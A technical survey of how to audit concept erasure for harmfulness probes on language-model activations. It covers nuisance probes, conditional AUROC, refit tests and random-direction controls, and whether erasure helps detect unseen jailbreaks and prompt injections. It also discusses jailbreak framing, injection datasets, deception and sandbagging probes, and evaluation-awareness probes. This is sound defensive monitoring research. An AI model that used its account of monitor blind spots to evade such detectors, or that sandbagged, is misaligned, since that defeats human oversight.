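After fitting an eraser, a developer needs to measure how much nuisance information remains and how much evidence of harm was lost. To check for remaining length information, for example, the developer trains a classifier to predict length from the erased activations. The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts, the type of classifier, and whether harmful and benign prompts are mixed together.

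### A linear probe on the fitting prompts

The easiest test is to train a linear probe for the nuisance on the prompts that the developer used to fit the eraser, but its result is known in advance. LEACE and Mean Projection make the group means equal on those prompts, so the best logistic regression gives every prompt the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. He and colleagues got this result for all 85 pairs of facial attributes with all four image models, and again for the chest radiographs. But on new photographs, a nonlinear classifier still recovered the erased attributes with an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903.

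The test can still reveal programming mistakes. A result above 0.5 suggests that the developer fitted the eraser on one scale and applied it on another, or recorded the wrong vector. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of recording the wrong vector. In one family of models, the last vector in the standard list of layer outputs has already passed through a final normalization step, so it isn't the residual stream that the last layer produced.

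Rounding errors can also leave the nuisance information in place, and some probes miss it. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, used LEACE to erase the difference between two classes of image, such as cats and dogs, from an image classifier's 512-number vectors. They tried to recover the class with two linear probes, one trained by gradient descent and one that solved a ridge regression directly. Guessing would be right half the time.

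| Precision of eraser and ridge solver | Gradient-trained probe | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Single (32-bit) | About 51% | 83% to 96% |
| Double (64-bit) | About 51% | About 51% |
| Three coarser formats | About 51% | About 51% |

The eraser fitted in single precision had left a faint but consistent trace of the class in a direction with almost no variance. A probe needs an enormous weight to use such a trace. Gradient descent builds up weights in small steps and would take far too long to reach it, while ridge regression calculates it directly. The larger rounding errors of the coarser formats broke up the trace, so their good result is no reason to prefer them. Sharma and Khattar changed the precision of the eraser and the solver together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They recommend fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a probe that solves for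 its weights directly. The trace could matter for a harmfulness probe too, because standardizing the erased activations would enlarge it.

A classifier used during the erasure is also a poor test of whether the erasure worked. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict a demographic attribute of the writer from the first one's internal vectors. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished vectors did substantially better on the same data. The nonlinear erasers in the previous section also train classifiers during erasure, so checking their results requires a newly trained classifier.

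### A new linear probe on held-out prompts

A more informative test uses three separate sets of prompts: one to fit the eraser, one to train the nuisance probe and one to test that probe. He and colleagues divided their images this way and kept all images of the same person in one set. On the photographs, the linear probe's average AUROC rose from 0.50 on the fitting data to between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images. With Sharma and Khattar's double-precision eraser, accuracy rose similarly, from about 51% to between 58.5% and 59.8%.

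An eraser that estimates its direction from a limited sample would likely leave small excesses like these. A developer can check this explanation by fitting the eraser on more prompts. If the AUROC doesn't move towards 0.5, the test prompts probably differ from the fitting prompts in some way that changes how length affects the activations.

Small test sets make it hard to tell a weak signal from none. For a probe with no information, the standard error of the AUROC with $n_1$ long and $n_0$ short test prompts is about

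$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 20 prompts of each kind, the standard error of a useless probe's AUC is 0.09, so the probe will often score anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. With 1,000 of each, the range shrinks to between 0.47 and 0.53. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, warn against treating an interval that contains 0.5 as proof of chance performance, because with 20 examples per group, an interval such as 0.327 to 0.647 is also compatible with a moderate effect. The developer should decide beforehand how much leakage is acceptable and check that the whole interval lies below that limit. Li and colleagues also resample whole tasks when they calculate intervals, because steps of the same task resemble each other. Rewordings of the same prompt should be resampled together for the same reason.

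He et al. estimated the noise in their audit by repeatedly shuffling the nuisance labels among training examples with the same task label and rerunning the audit. They set the threshold at the AUROC that only 2.5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. It was about 0.52 for the photographs and about 0.58 for the radiographs, where some groups were tiny. A result counts as evidence of leakage only if it exceeds this threshold.

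### A nonlinear probe

A small neural network is a much stricter test of the removal than a linear probe. He and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and averaged the predictions of three trained from different random starts. Their AUROCs on the photographs were 0.863 to 0.903, far above those of the linear probe on the same erased vectors.

When only a nonlinear classifier can recover the removed information, how serious this is depends on the harmfulness probe. A linear probe can't use that information, so the linear audit is the relevant one. If the deployed probe is a neural network or an attention probe, the developer should audit with a classifier at least as flexible. A nonlinear audit with AUROC well above chance shows that the information is still there. An AUROC near chance is weaker evidence that it is gone, because the network may have had too little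 data or the wrong design.

### A probe within each harm label

All of these tests mix harmful and benign prompts, so they can miss conditional leakage. In the running example, where 90% of long prompts and 10% of short ones are harmful, LEACE leaves only the score $x_1 - 0.4x_2$. Across the whole dataset, this score predicts length with an AUROC of 0.52. Within either the harmful or the benign prompts, it ranks short prompts above long ones with an AUROC of 0.85.

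To measure this, He and colleagues calculate the nuisance AUROC separately for each label and average the two values. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC for telling long harmful prompts from short harmful ones, and $A_0$ the same for benign prompts. The conditional AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}} = v_1 A_1 + v_0 A_0, \qquad v_y = \frac{n_{y,\text{long}}\; n_{y,\text{short}}}{n_{1,\text{long}}\; n_{1,\text{short}} + n_{0,\text{long}}\; n_{0,\text{short}}}$$

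where $n_{1,\text{long}}$ is the number of long harmful test prompts, and so on. Each label is weighted by the number of long-short pairs it contains.

The radiographs show how much difference this makes. After LEACE, the best nuisance classifier that He and colleagues trained detected chest tubes with an overall AUROC of 0.804. To judge this number, they compared it with what someone could achieve by knowing only whether a patient had pneumothorax:

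$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2} = 0.886$$

Here $\beta$ is the label-nuisance association. The erased vectors still reveal information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), far above the 0.58 that noise could explain. An auditor might miss this because 0.804 is lower.

An AUROC above 0.886 would prove leakage, because no classifier could exceed that value if the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. A lower AUROC is inconclusive, because erasure can make comparisons between patients with different diagnoses less accurate, which pulls down the overall figure. Those comparisons dominate when the association is strong, since at most a share $1-|\beta|$ of all pairs have the same diagnosis (23% for the radiographs).

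Comparing erasers by overall AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. On the radiographs, the overall AUROC for predicting tubes was 0.857 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.804 after ordinary LEACE, which made the task-conditional version look worse. Within diagnoses, the two were almost equal, at 0.767 and 0.771. The overall gap exists because task-conditional LEACE is designed to leave the diagnosis readable, and the diagnosis predicts tubes.

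On the photographs, the conditional AUROC after LEACE was 0.860 to 0.900, close to the overall figure because most of the attributes were only weakly associated. A nonlinear classifier kept 91.5% to 97.3% of its advantage over chance after erasure, so almost all of the within-label information was still available to it.

The average of $A_1$ and $A_0$ can be 0.5 even when length is perfectly readable under both labels, so it is best to report all three values. For example, suppose a coordinate is high for long harmful prompts and short benign ones, and low for the rest. Ranking prompts by this coordinate gives an AUROC of 1 among harmful prompts and 0 among benign ones, and these can cancel in the average. Training a separate nuisance probe for each label avoids the cancellation. Giving a single linear probe the harm label as an extra input doesn't prevent it, because the probe still has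 to use the same direction for both labels.

It also helps to check how much weight each comparison receives. Each radiograph test set had 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and about 250 with both. Because there were also 3,174 images with neither, the comparison that depends on those 34 images received slightly more than half of the weight. Small groups also made it harder to choose the strongest classifier. With two other image models, the procedure for choosing between a linear and a nonlinear classifier gave conditional AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648, but the nonlinear classifier alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. It is safer to report the result from the strongest classifier.

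Within-label leakage can come from too little fitting data or from the eraser's design. He and colleagues refitted the erasers on data that included the test images. Task-conditional LEACE then left almost no linear leakage within either diagnosis, but the AUROCs after ordinary LEACE were still 0.564 and 0.530, so more fitting data would not have made ordinary LEACE remove everything.

### The refit test

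Researchers often test whether a model uses some information by deleting a probe's direction and checking whether the model's accuracy changes. A developer might likewise delete one length direction from a harmfulness probe's inputs and, if the AUROC stays steady, conclude that the probe never relied on length.

In Jiang's counterexample, the activation contains the same information twice, $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate just as well. If a later part of the model reads the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses, and if it reads the second, nothing changes. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$, because $y$ is still in the activation in both cases.

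The refit test is to train a new probe after the deletion. Jiang ran it on small sequence models that had learned three tasks, such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then used INLP to delete more directions, up to 100. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set removed 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task. The models therefore depended on information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted.

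In one run, a new probe performed at chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task. Only a result like this suggests that a model can solve a task without the deleted information, and even then the information could remain in a nonlinear form.

LEACE and Mean Projection avoid the problem in the two-copy example because the cross-covariance is proportional to $(1,1)$, and deleting that direction leaves $(0,0)$. The refit test is therefore most useful for detecting that a developer has deleted a probe's weight vector instead of the cross-covariance. If the harmfulness probe's AUROC falls when an eraser is placed in front of it, the evidence it used may likewise still be available in other directions, and only retraining the probe can show what was lost.

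### Harm detection within and between groups

A drop in the retrained probe's overall AUROC for harm is hard to interpret, because the probe may have lost a shortcut, as intended, or lost evidence of harm. To distinguish the two, the developer can calculate AUROC separately for pairs of harmful and benign prompts of the same length and for pairs that differ in length. The table shows both for the running example on training-like data. Its last two rows give the share of harmful prompts the probe catches when a single threshold flags 1% of all benign prompts.

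| Measurement | No erasure | LEACE | Deletes only $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all pairs | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, same length | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, long harmful against short benign | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, short harmful against long benign | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Long harmful prompts caught | 65% | 3% | 37% |
| Short harmful prompts caught | 3% | 33% | 37% |

The same-length AUROC rises after LEACE, so a developer who looked only within length groups would think that erasure had helped. Comparisons between groups show that the probe is still biased by length. Without erasure, it separates long harmful prompts from short benign ones almost perfectly but gets most pairs of short harmful and long benign prompts wrong, which indicates that it uses length as a shortcut. After LEACE, the imbalance reverses because the probe overcorrects for length. The third eraser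 produces the same AUROC in every comparison, as expected from a probe that detects only harm if harm is equally easy to detect at both lengths.

Catch rates can show differences that AUROC misses. Llorente-Saguer found that among harm detectors with an AUROC above 0.96, the differences in true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate were more than ten times the differences in AUROC. The same study tested two published safety classifiers. ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught 30.4% of harmful prompts, and Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.959 but caught 57.6%. An eraser that lowers AUROC by 0.02 could therefore have a large effect on how many harmful prompts a deployed filter catches.

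To check topic removal, the developer needs harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) fitted harm probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on pairs of requests that share a topic and have similar phrasing but ask for different actions. It also shuffled the harmless requests among the pairs within each category to see whether the exact pairing mattered beyond the category. Running such a test before and after erasing topic would show whether the probe can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject.

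To check whether formatting information was removed, the developer can put harmless content in the format of an attack. Li and colleagues did this with a probe that distinguished screenshots of web pages with malicious banners from screenshots of clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, with an ordinary website instruction, or with nothing but a coloured rectangle. The probe distinguished gibberish banners from clean pages about as well as it had malicious ones. When they compared malicious banners with gibberish directly, the interval for the AUROC included 0.5, which is chance level. A text version of this test would put harmless requests into the numbered lists or code blocks common in the harmful data. If erasing the formatting information worked, the probe should flag fewer of these requests and still catch as many real attacks.

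### Random directions as a control

Deleting any set of directions removes some information, so a fall in harm AUROC doesn't by itself show that the nuisance directions mattered more than others. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) introduced a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions and compares the drop in performance. If random deletion hurts performance as much as targeted deletion, the experiment provides no evidence that the erased property mattered.

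The control is informative only when the erasure deletes few directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased three grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Its accuracy was 94.1% before erasure.

| Property | Eraser | Directions in random control | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random deletion |
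|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so deleting 765 or 779 random directions leaves almost nothing behind, and we can learn little about grammar from the comparison. With LEACE and Mean Projection, random deletion had little effect, but erasing the property clearly did damage. Jiang had a similar problem on a bracket-matching task with vectors of 128 coordinates. Deleting 100 random directions reduced one transformer's above-chance accuracy by 59%.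 Deleting 32 random directions reduced it by only 4%, compared with 83% for 32 targeted ones.

Random deletion is too weak a control for a harmfulness probe. Deleting $k$ random directions from a $d$-dimensional activation removes on average $k/d$ of its squared length. For the combined eraser, with 17 directions and 4,096 coordinates, this is 0.4%, so random deletion will hardly ever change the harm AUROC. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that, across 472 combinations of concept and model, deleting a concept's own direction reduced the separation between its classes by 66.3% on average, while deleting each of ten random directions reduced it by only about $1/d$.

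A fairer control deletes random directions that account for as much of the activations' variance as the nuisance directions do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its random control lacked this match, so it couldn't separate the effect of deleting those particular directions from the effect of deleting any directions the model uses heavily. Jiang matched the variance to within 20%, and deleting the matched random directions reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. A developer can get a rough match by shuffling the nuisance labels and refitting the eraser, because the cross-covariance with shuffled labels is only sampling noise, which mostly points along high-variance directions.

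Comparing the nuisance eraser with a single random eraser is not enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results varied so much between random choices of directions that a single draw could make a relevant feature look irrelevant. If the nuisance eraser's directions were no different from random ones, it would do more damage than all of 99 random erasers only 1% of the time.

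Deleting random directions can also disrupt a running model more than expected. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), deleting a probe's direction from every token left 98% to 99% of the model's choices unchanged, while deleting single random directions left only 75% to 96% unchanged. The suggested explanation is that the random deletions disturbed other directions that the model was using. An eraser for a harmfulness probe works on a copy of the activations and can't disrupt the model, so the developer should compare retrained probes rather than the model's answers.

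As another control, Elazar and colleagues proposed retraining with the erased label as an extra input. If performance recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy returned to at least 96.5% for all three properties after LEACE, but only to 87.1% for grammatical relations after INLP. Recovery is harder to interpret for a harmfulness probe, because the probe can use the returned label as a shortcut again. In the running example, giving the probe each prompt's length raises its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.98 on training-like data, but the original score of 0.97 also depended on length.

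### Reading the prompts whose scores change most

Averages can show that erasure removed evidence of harm, but the developer has to read individual prompts to learn what kind. The developer scores the same held-out prompts with two probes, one trained on the activations before erasure and one on the activations after it, converts each set of scores to ranks so that their scales match, and sorts the prompts by how much their ranks changed. Reading the prompts with the 50 largest rises and falls, separately for harmful and benign prompts, takes perhaps an hour or two.

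For linear probes, the change in raw score is itself a linear function of the activation. In the running example it is

$$(x_1 - 0.4x_2) - (x_1 + 0.66x_2) = -1.06\,x_2$$

so scores fall for long prompts and rise for short ones, whether or not they are harmful. That pattern confirms that the eraser acts on length, but it doesn't show whether the correction is the right size. For that, the developer has to look at which prompts cross the threshold. Long recipes that are no longer flagged are a success, and long requests for forged documents that are no longer flagged are a cost.

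Reading the prompts whose probe scores fall furthest is especially useful for topic, where the nuisance label may be too broad. Suppose a developer erases "chemistry" and the harmful prompts with the largest drops are nearly all requests for synthesis instructions, while scores for harmful questions about laboratory theft barely change. The erased direction then probably contained information about dangerous instructions as well as chemistry. The reader may also find an unlabelled nuisance, such as a phrase that appears in every prompt from one source. Because a reader can easily find a pattern in any 50 prompts, they should also read a list from one of the random erasers, without knowing which list is which.

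### A checklist for the audit

The developer should use the same layer, token and pooling as the deployed probe in every check, and set the acceptable limits before looking at any results.

| Test | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Linear nuisance probe, fitting prompts | 0.5 | The code works. This says nothing about new prompts. |
| | Above 0.5 | Look for a scaling mistake, the wrong vector or rounding errors. With a within-label eraser, some excess is normal. |
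| New linear nuisance probe, held-out prompts | Whole interval below the limit | Little linear nuisance information remains overall on prompts like these. |
| | Above the limit | Fit on more prompts. If that doesn't help, the fitting prompts are unlike the test prompts. With a within-label eraser, go by the within-label test. |
| | Interval too wide | The test is inconclusive. Collect more prompts. |
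| Nonlinear nuisance probe | Well above chance | A nonlinear harmfulness probe could use the nuisance. A linear one could not use the nonlinear part. |
| | Near chance | This classifier found nothing, but another might. |
| Nuisance probe within each harm label | Near chance for both labels | The classifier found nothing beyond what the harm label reveals. |
| | Above chance for either label | Nuisance information remains. Try a within-label eraser or balanced fitting prompts. |
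| Overall nuisance AUROC against $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lvert\beta\rvert}{2}$ | Higher | The activations reveal more about the nuisance than the harm label does. |
| | Lower | Inconclusive. Go by the within-label test. |
| Harm AUROC within and between groups | Similar for every type of pair | No sign that the probe relies on this nuisance. |
| | Higher for pairs that follow the association | The shortcut probably remains. |
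| | Lower for pairs that follow the association | The probe is overcorrecting for the nuisance. |
| | Lower than before for every type of pair | Erasure has removed evidence of harm. |
| Catch rate in each group at the chosen threshold | Falls sharply in one group | The filter now misses attacks of that kind, whatever the overall AUROC. |
| Random erasers of equal rank and similar variance | Much less damage than the nuisance eraser | The loss is specific to the deleted directions. The harm AUROCs by group show whether it was a shortcut. |
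| | Similar damage | Too many directions were deleted, or the loss is noise. |
| Prompts whose ranks change most | Benign prompts with the nuisance fall | The eraser is doing its job. |
| | Harmful prompts of one kind fall below the threshold | The nuisance label includes part of the harm. Narrow it or stop erasing it. |

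## Whether erasure improves detection of unseen attacks

No one appears to have published a test of whether harmfulness probes detect unseen kinds of attack better when length, topic or formatting information is erased from the activations before training. In the closest experiment, researchers erased information about which dataset each prompt came from, and this made the probe slightly worse on unseen datasets on average.

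### Erasing the source of each prompt

Fomin ran this experiment on his collection of malicious and benign datasets, holding out each of 17 datasets in turn. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injections. The probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations.

To find the directions to delete, he trained a linear classifier to tell the 17 datasets apart. Its prediction depends only on the differences between its 17 scores, so it uses at most 16 directions. He deleted those directions and then trained the harm probe.

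Erasure lowered the average result on held-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points. Deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average over ten draws, so the loss came from the particular directions erased. Results on individual datasets changed much more. The ordinary probe caught 71.4% of the attacks in LLMail, a set of emails containing injected instructions, and erasure raised that by 21.4 points. On InjecAgent, where the attacks arrive in the output of software tools, detection fell by 34.4 points from 98.9%.

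Both datasets contain only attacks, and AUROC also requires benign prompts, so these figures must be the share of attacks caught at a fixed threshold. Erasure can shift all of a probe's scores up or down, which may explain some of the change. The loss was also broader than the two extremes suggest. LLMail has nearly ten times as many prompts as InjecAgent, so if the average counts every prompt equally, detection on the other 15 datasets fell by about 3.8 points on average.

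Dataset identity is unusually hard to erase without also erasing information about harm, because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label. The directions that identify the source also contained 9.2% of the squared length of the harm probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Length or formatting might overlap less with harm. Fomin also removed the directions of a classifier's weights from the activations, instead of those of the cross-covariance. This does not guarantee equal group means, so his result doesn't show how LEACE would have performed.

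Fomin tried several other remedies, but none closed the gap between familiar and unseen datasets. One was domain-adversarial training, a nonlinear method related to erasure that trains a network so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset. It raised the average by 0.4 points, but its effect on individual datasets varied widely. Fomin found no settings that were both better on average and stable across random seeds. On Gemma-3-27B, he decomposed the activations into many sparse features and set 22 suspected shortcuts to zero, which raised the average by 0.7 points.

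The choice of token made a larger difference on some datasets. At the last token of the user's message, the probe detected 43% of HarmBench prompts. At the last token of the whole chat template, it detected 65%, but its detection of LLMail fell from 71% to 29%. A developer who compares probes before and after erasure should therefore use the same token for both, or choose each probe's token separately on validation data.

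Detection also depends on how new the attack is. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of them when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both together. A test that leaves out a single dataset may therefore leave very similar attacks in the training data.

### Why erasure can help with one attack and hurt with another

The running example produces the same kind of mixed result. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC for comparing harmful prompts of length $i$ with benign prompts of length $j$, where L means long and S means short. If a share $a$ of the harmful prompts and a share $b$ of the benign ones are long, the overall AUROC is

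$$ab\,A_{LL} + a(1-b)\,A_{LS} + (1-a)b\,A_{SL} + (1-a)(1-b)\,A_{SS}$$

A developer can measure the four AUROCs once and then estimate performance for any mix of lengths, as long as prompts within each group stay similar.

Suppose the training data has a label-nuisance association of 0.8, so 90% of the benign prompts are short. A new family of attacks then appears, while benign traffic stays the same.

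| New attacks | No erasure | LEACE | Deletes only $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| All long | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

LEACE improves detection of short attacks because the ordinary probe gives short prompts low harmfulness scores. It worsens detection of long attacks because the retrained probe lowers the score as prompts get longer. With the eraser that deletes only $x_2$, the probe detects short and long attacks equally well, but the ordinary probe is still better on long ones. Whether erasure improves detection of unseen attacks therefore depends on how long those attacks are.

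Something similar may explain Fomin's results. His benign data includes the Enron collection of company emails, so a probe could learn to treat email formatting as a sign that a prompt is benign. Deleting that cue would help the probe detect the LLMail attacks, which are also emails. The InjecAgent attacks may have shared formatting with malicious training prompts, in which case deletion removed a useful cue. Fomin does not test this explanation.

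### Keeping a few directions instead of deleting a few

Erasing a nuisance requires a label for it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead chose a small set of directions for a probe to use and discarded the rest. This also removes any unlabelled nuisances that lie outside the chosen directions.

Their probes detected deception, not harmful requests. They trained the probes on responses from role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The activations came from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were averaged over the response tokens.

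Yoo and Skapars used the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data as candidate directions. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Probes trained within those components on each target dataset's own labels reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the components contained enough information to detect deception in all three targets.

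They then tested how well a probe trained only on role-playing data could do if it used the right components. A search started with no components, repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, and stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. It chose 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. Because the search uses target labels, the resulting probe shows what selection could achieve but is not a realistic detector for unseen data.

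To choose components without target data, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight role-playing examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6. The researchers trained a probe on the 19 components that scored 6 in both of two runs.

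| Directions available to the probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Selecting components from their descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on the first dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe reached 0.874, which left little room to improve. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets in the table, so the gain did not come merely from using fewer dimensions.

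A new probe restricted to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred only about as well as one that used every direction. Yoo and Skapars suggest that these components encode surface features of the role-playing data. A large weight alone may therefore be a poor reason to keep a direction when building a harmfulness probe.

Choosing the components that best separated the target data also failed in some cases, with a below-chance result on sandbagging. This may be because a component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both the training and target data, but in opposite directions. The probe would then give that component the wrong sign on the target data, and erasing length or formatting information would not correct this.

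These results support the idea that a probe can transfer better when it has fewer directions to use. They come from one model, one layer and one training dataset, and they do not show that length, topic or formatting caused the original probe's failures. Keeping only 19 of 4,096 dimensions also removes far more than deleting 17 does, and it might destroy a harm signal spread over many directions.

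Casademunt and colleagues (2025), whose way of describing directions Yoo and Skapars adopted, used a similar method while fine-tuning a language model. To reduce misaligned behaviour, they deleted the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations, so the model had to fit the data without them. A probe retrained after erasure is under the same kind of constraint. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the aim was better behaviour, so the method's success there is little evidence of whether a probe on a fixed model would catch new attacks.

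### When framing is the evidence

Many jailbreaks keep the goal of a familiar harmful request but change its framing, for example by setting it in a film script in which a character explains how to cheat in an online exam. The aim of erasing the framing would be to leave only the goal. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) separated the two but used the framing to detect the attack.

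They started from existing harmful and benign prompts and had GPT-4.1 write versions that kept the goal and changed the framing, or kept the framing and changed the goal. This gave 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network that turns each activation into two vectors, one for goal and one for framing:

1. The training objective pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal, and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing, while pushing other pairs apart.
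2. A penalty on the squared inner product discourages the two vectors from pointing in similar directions.
3. A decoder has to reconstruct the original activation from the two vectors, so the network cannot simply discard information.

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It measures how far a prompt's framing departs from that of about 1,200 benign prompts and flags prompts above the 95th percentile. Its accuracy across eight language models was 0.74 to 0.94 when the layer was chosen using a set of calibration prompts. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses internal activations, had an accuracy of 0.59 to 0.75.

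FrameShield's results show that framing can be useful evidence of a jailbreak, so erasing it could make detection worse. The reason is the same as for topic. Most people who ask for exam-cheating instructions inside a film script want the instructions, so a jailbreak probe can reasonably treat the framing as suspicious. But a probe meant to judge the request itself should ignore the framing, because otherwise it would flag harmless requests framed the same way.

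The separation was also incomplete. In the main results that Farzam and colleagues report for four models, framing explained 22% to 29% of the variation in the framing vectors, and goal explained 18% to 20%. Some of the detection may therefore have come from the goal. Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalize to unseen goals because it depends on framing. New framings are a harder test, but in the main comparison the harmful prompts came from the same collection used to train the network, and GPT-4.1 had based their framings on the original jailbreaks.

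### Changing the training prompts

A developer can also break the association between nuisance features and the label by adding prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used by a real person. Earlier probes had learned from benchmark questions, often in multiple-choice format, and ordinary chat messages, so format was correlated with purpose.

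Devbunova built the two missing combinations. She had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in conversational form. She also matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and chat messages. The table shows how often a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, conversational | User requests, benchmark format | User requests, conversational |
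|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two original groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The first probe evidently relied on format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it, so it was not responding to formal language. Adding the missing combinations reduced the error on reformatted requests from 94.5% to 7.2%.

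But the second probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, and three of those groups came from a recognisable source (the dialogue benchmark, the chat collection or DeepSeek-V3's rewrites). The probe may have learned to recognise those sources. It classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, even though both datasets are benchmarks. Devbunova concludes that such probes are not general safety monitors. These prompts look much like user requests, so the result is hard to interpret, but it provides no evidence that the probe recognises unfamiliar kinds of test.

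Rewriting can also introduce new nuisances. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answer when it rewrote a multiple-choice question. The first probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests when these answers were present and about 94% after Devbunova removed them, so the answers had hidden part of the probe's dependence on format.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) changed the training data for a harm detector on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent update instead of attention. A detector trained on plain prompts flagged 78% of harmless requests wrapped in a jailbreak template. After they added wrapped prompts to the training data, with the harmless ones labelled benign, the rate fell to 0%. The detector still caught every harmful prompt in the test, wrapped or plain.

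That is a larger improvement than any erasure study has shown for a harm detector, but it is a reduction in false alarms on wrapped benign prompts. The original detector already caught every wrapped harmful prompt, so the new data could not improve detection. Bosco and Srinivasan do not say whether the test used templates absent from training. They report that the method failed at one of the two places where they read activations in Zamba2, a model that combines attention with recurrent updates.

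Kale and Vishwanath improved their prompt-injection probes in much the same way, by adding harmless notices in the attack's format. In all three studies, the added prompts targeted a cue the researchers had already found, so none shows that the benefit extends to cues the researchers had not identified.

Adding prompts has an important advantage over ordinary LEACE when the researcher can make every combination of harmfulness and the nuisance. The new prompts weaken the association between the two in the training data, so the probe can learn to ignore the nuisance without having to give long and short prompts the same average score. The probe can also keep any part of the nuisance that is still useful, which an eraser would delete.

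### What erasure offers when harmful prompts are missing

Harmful prompts are often harder to add to the training set than benign ones, which are easy to find in every length and format. A developer may have attacks from only one testing campaign, all in the same format, and rules on dangerous material may prevent anyone from writing more.

Suppose the training data in the running example consists of long harmful prompts and short benign ones, and the developer can add long benign prompts but has no short harmful ones. The developer can either train on the added prompts directly or fit LEACE or Mean Projection on the long and short benign prompts alone, apply the eraser to all the prompts, and then train the probe. The table shows the AUROC for the hardest comparison, between short harmful prompts and long benign ones, when all groups are equally large and the probe is a linear discriminant.

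| Training method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.03 |
| Long benign prompts added | 0.73 |
| Long benign prompts added, length erased | 0.92 |

The probe learns from the added benign prompts that some long prompts are harmless. But all the short prompts in the data are still benign, so the probe still treats shortness as a sign of safety. The eraser removes that cue too. In effect, it applies what was learned about length from the benign prompts to harmful prompts that the developer does not have.

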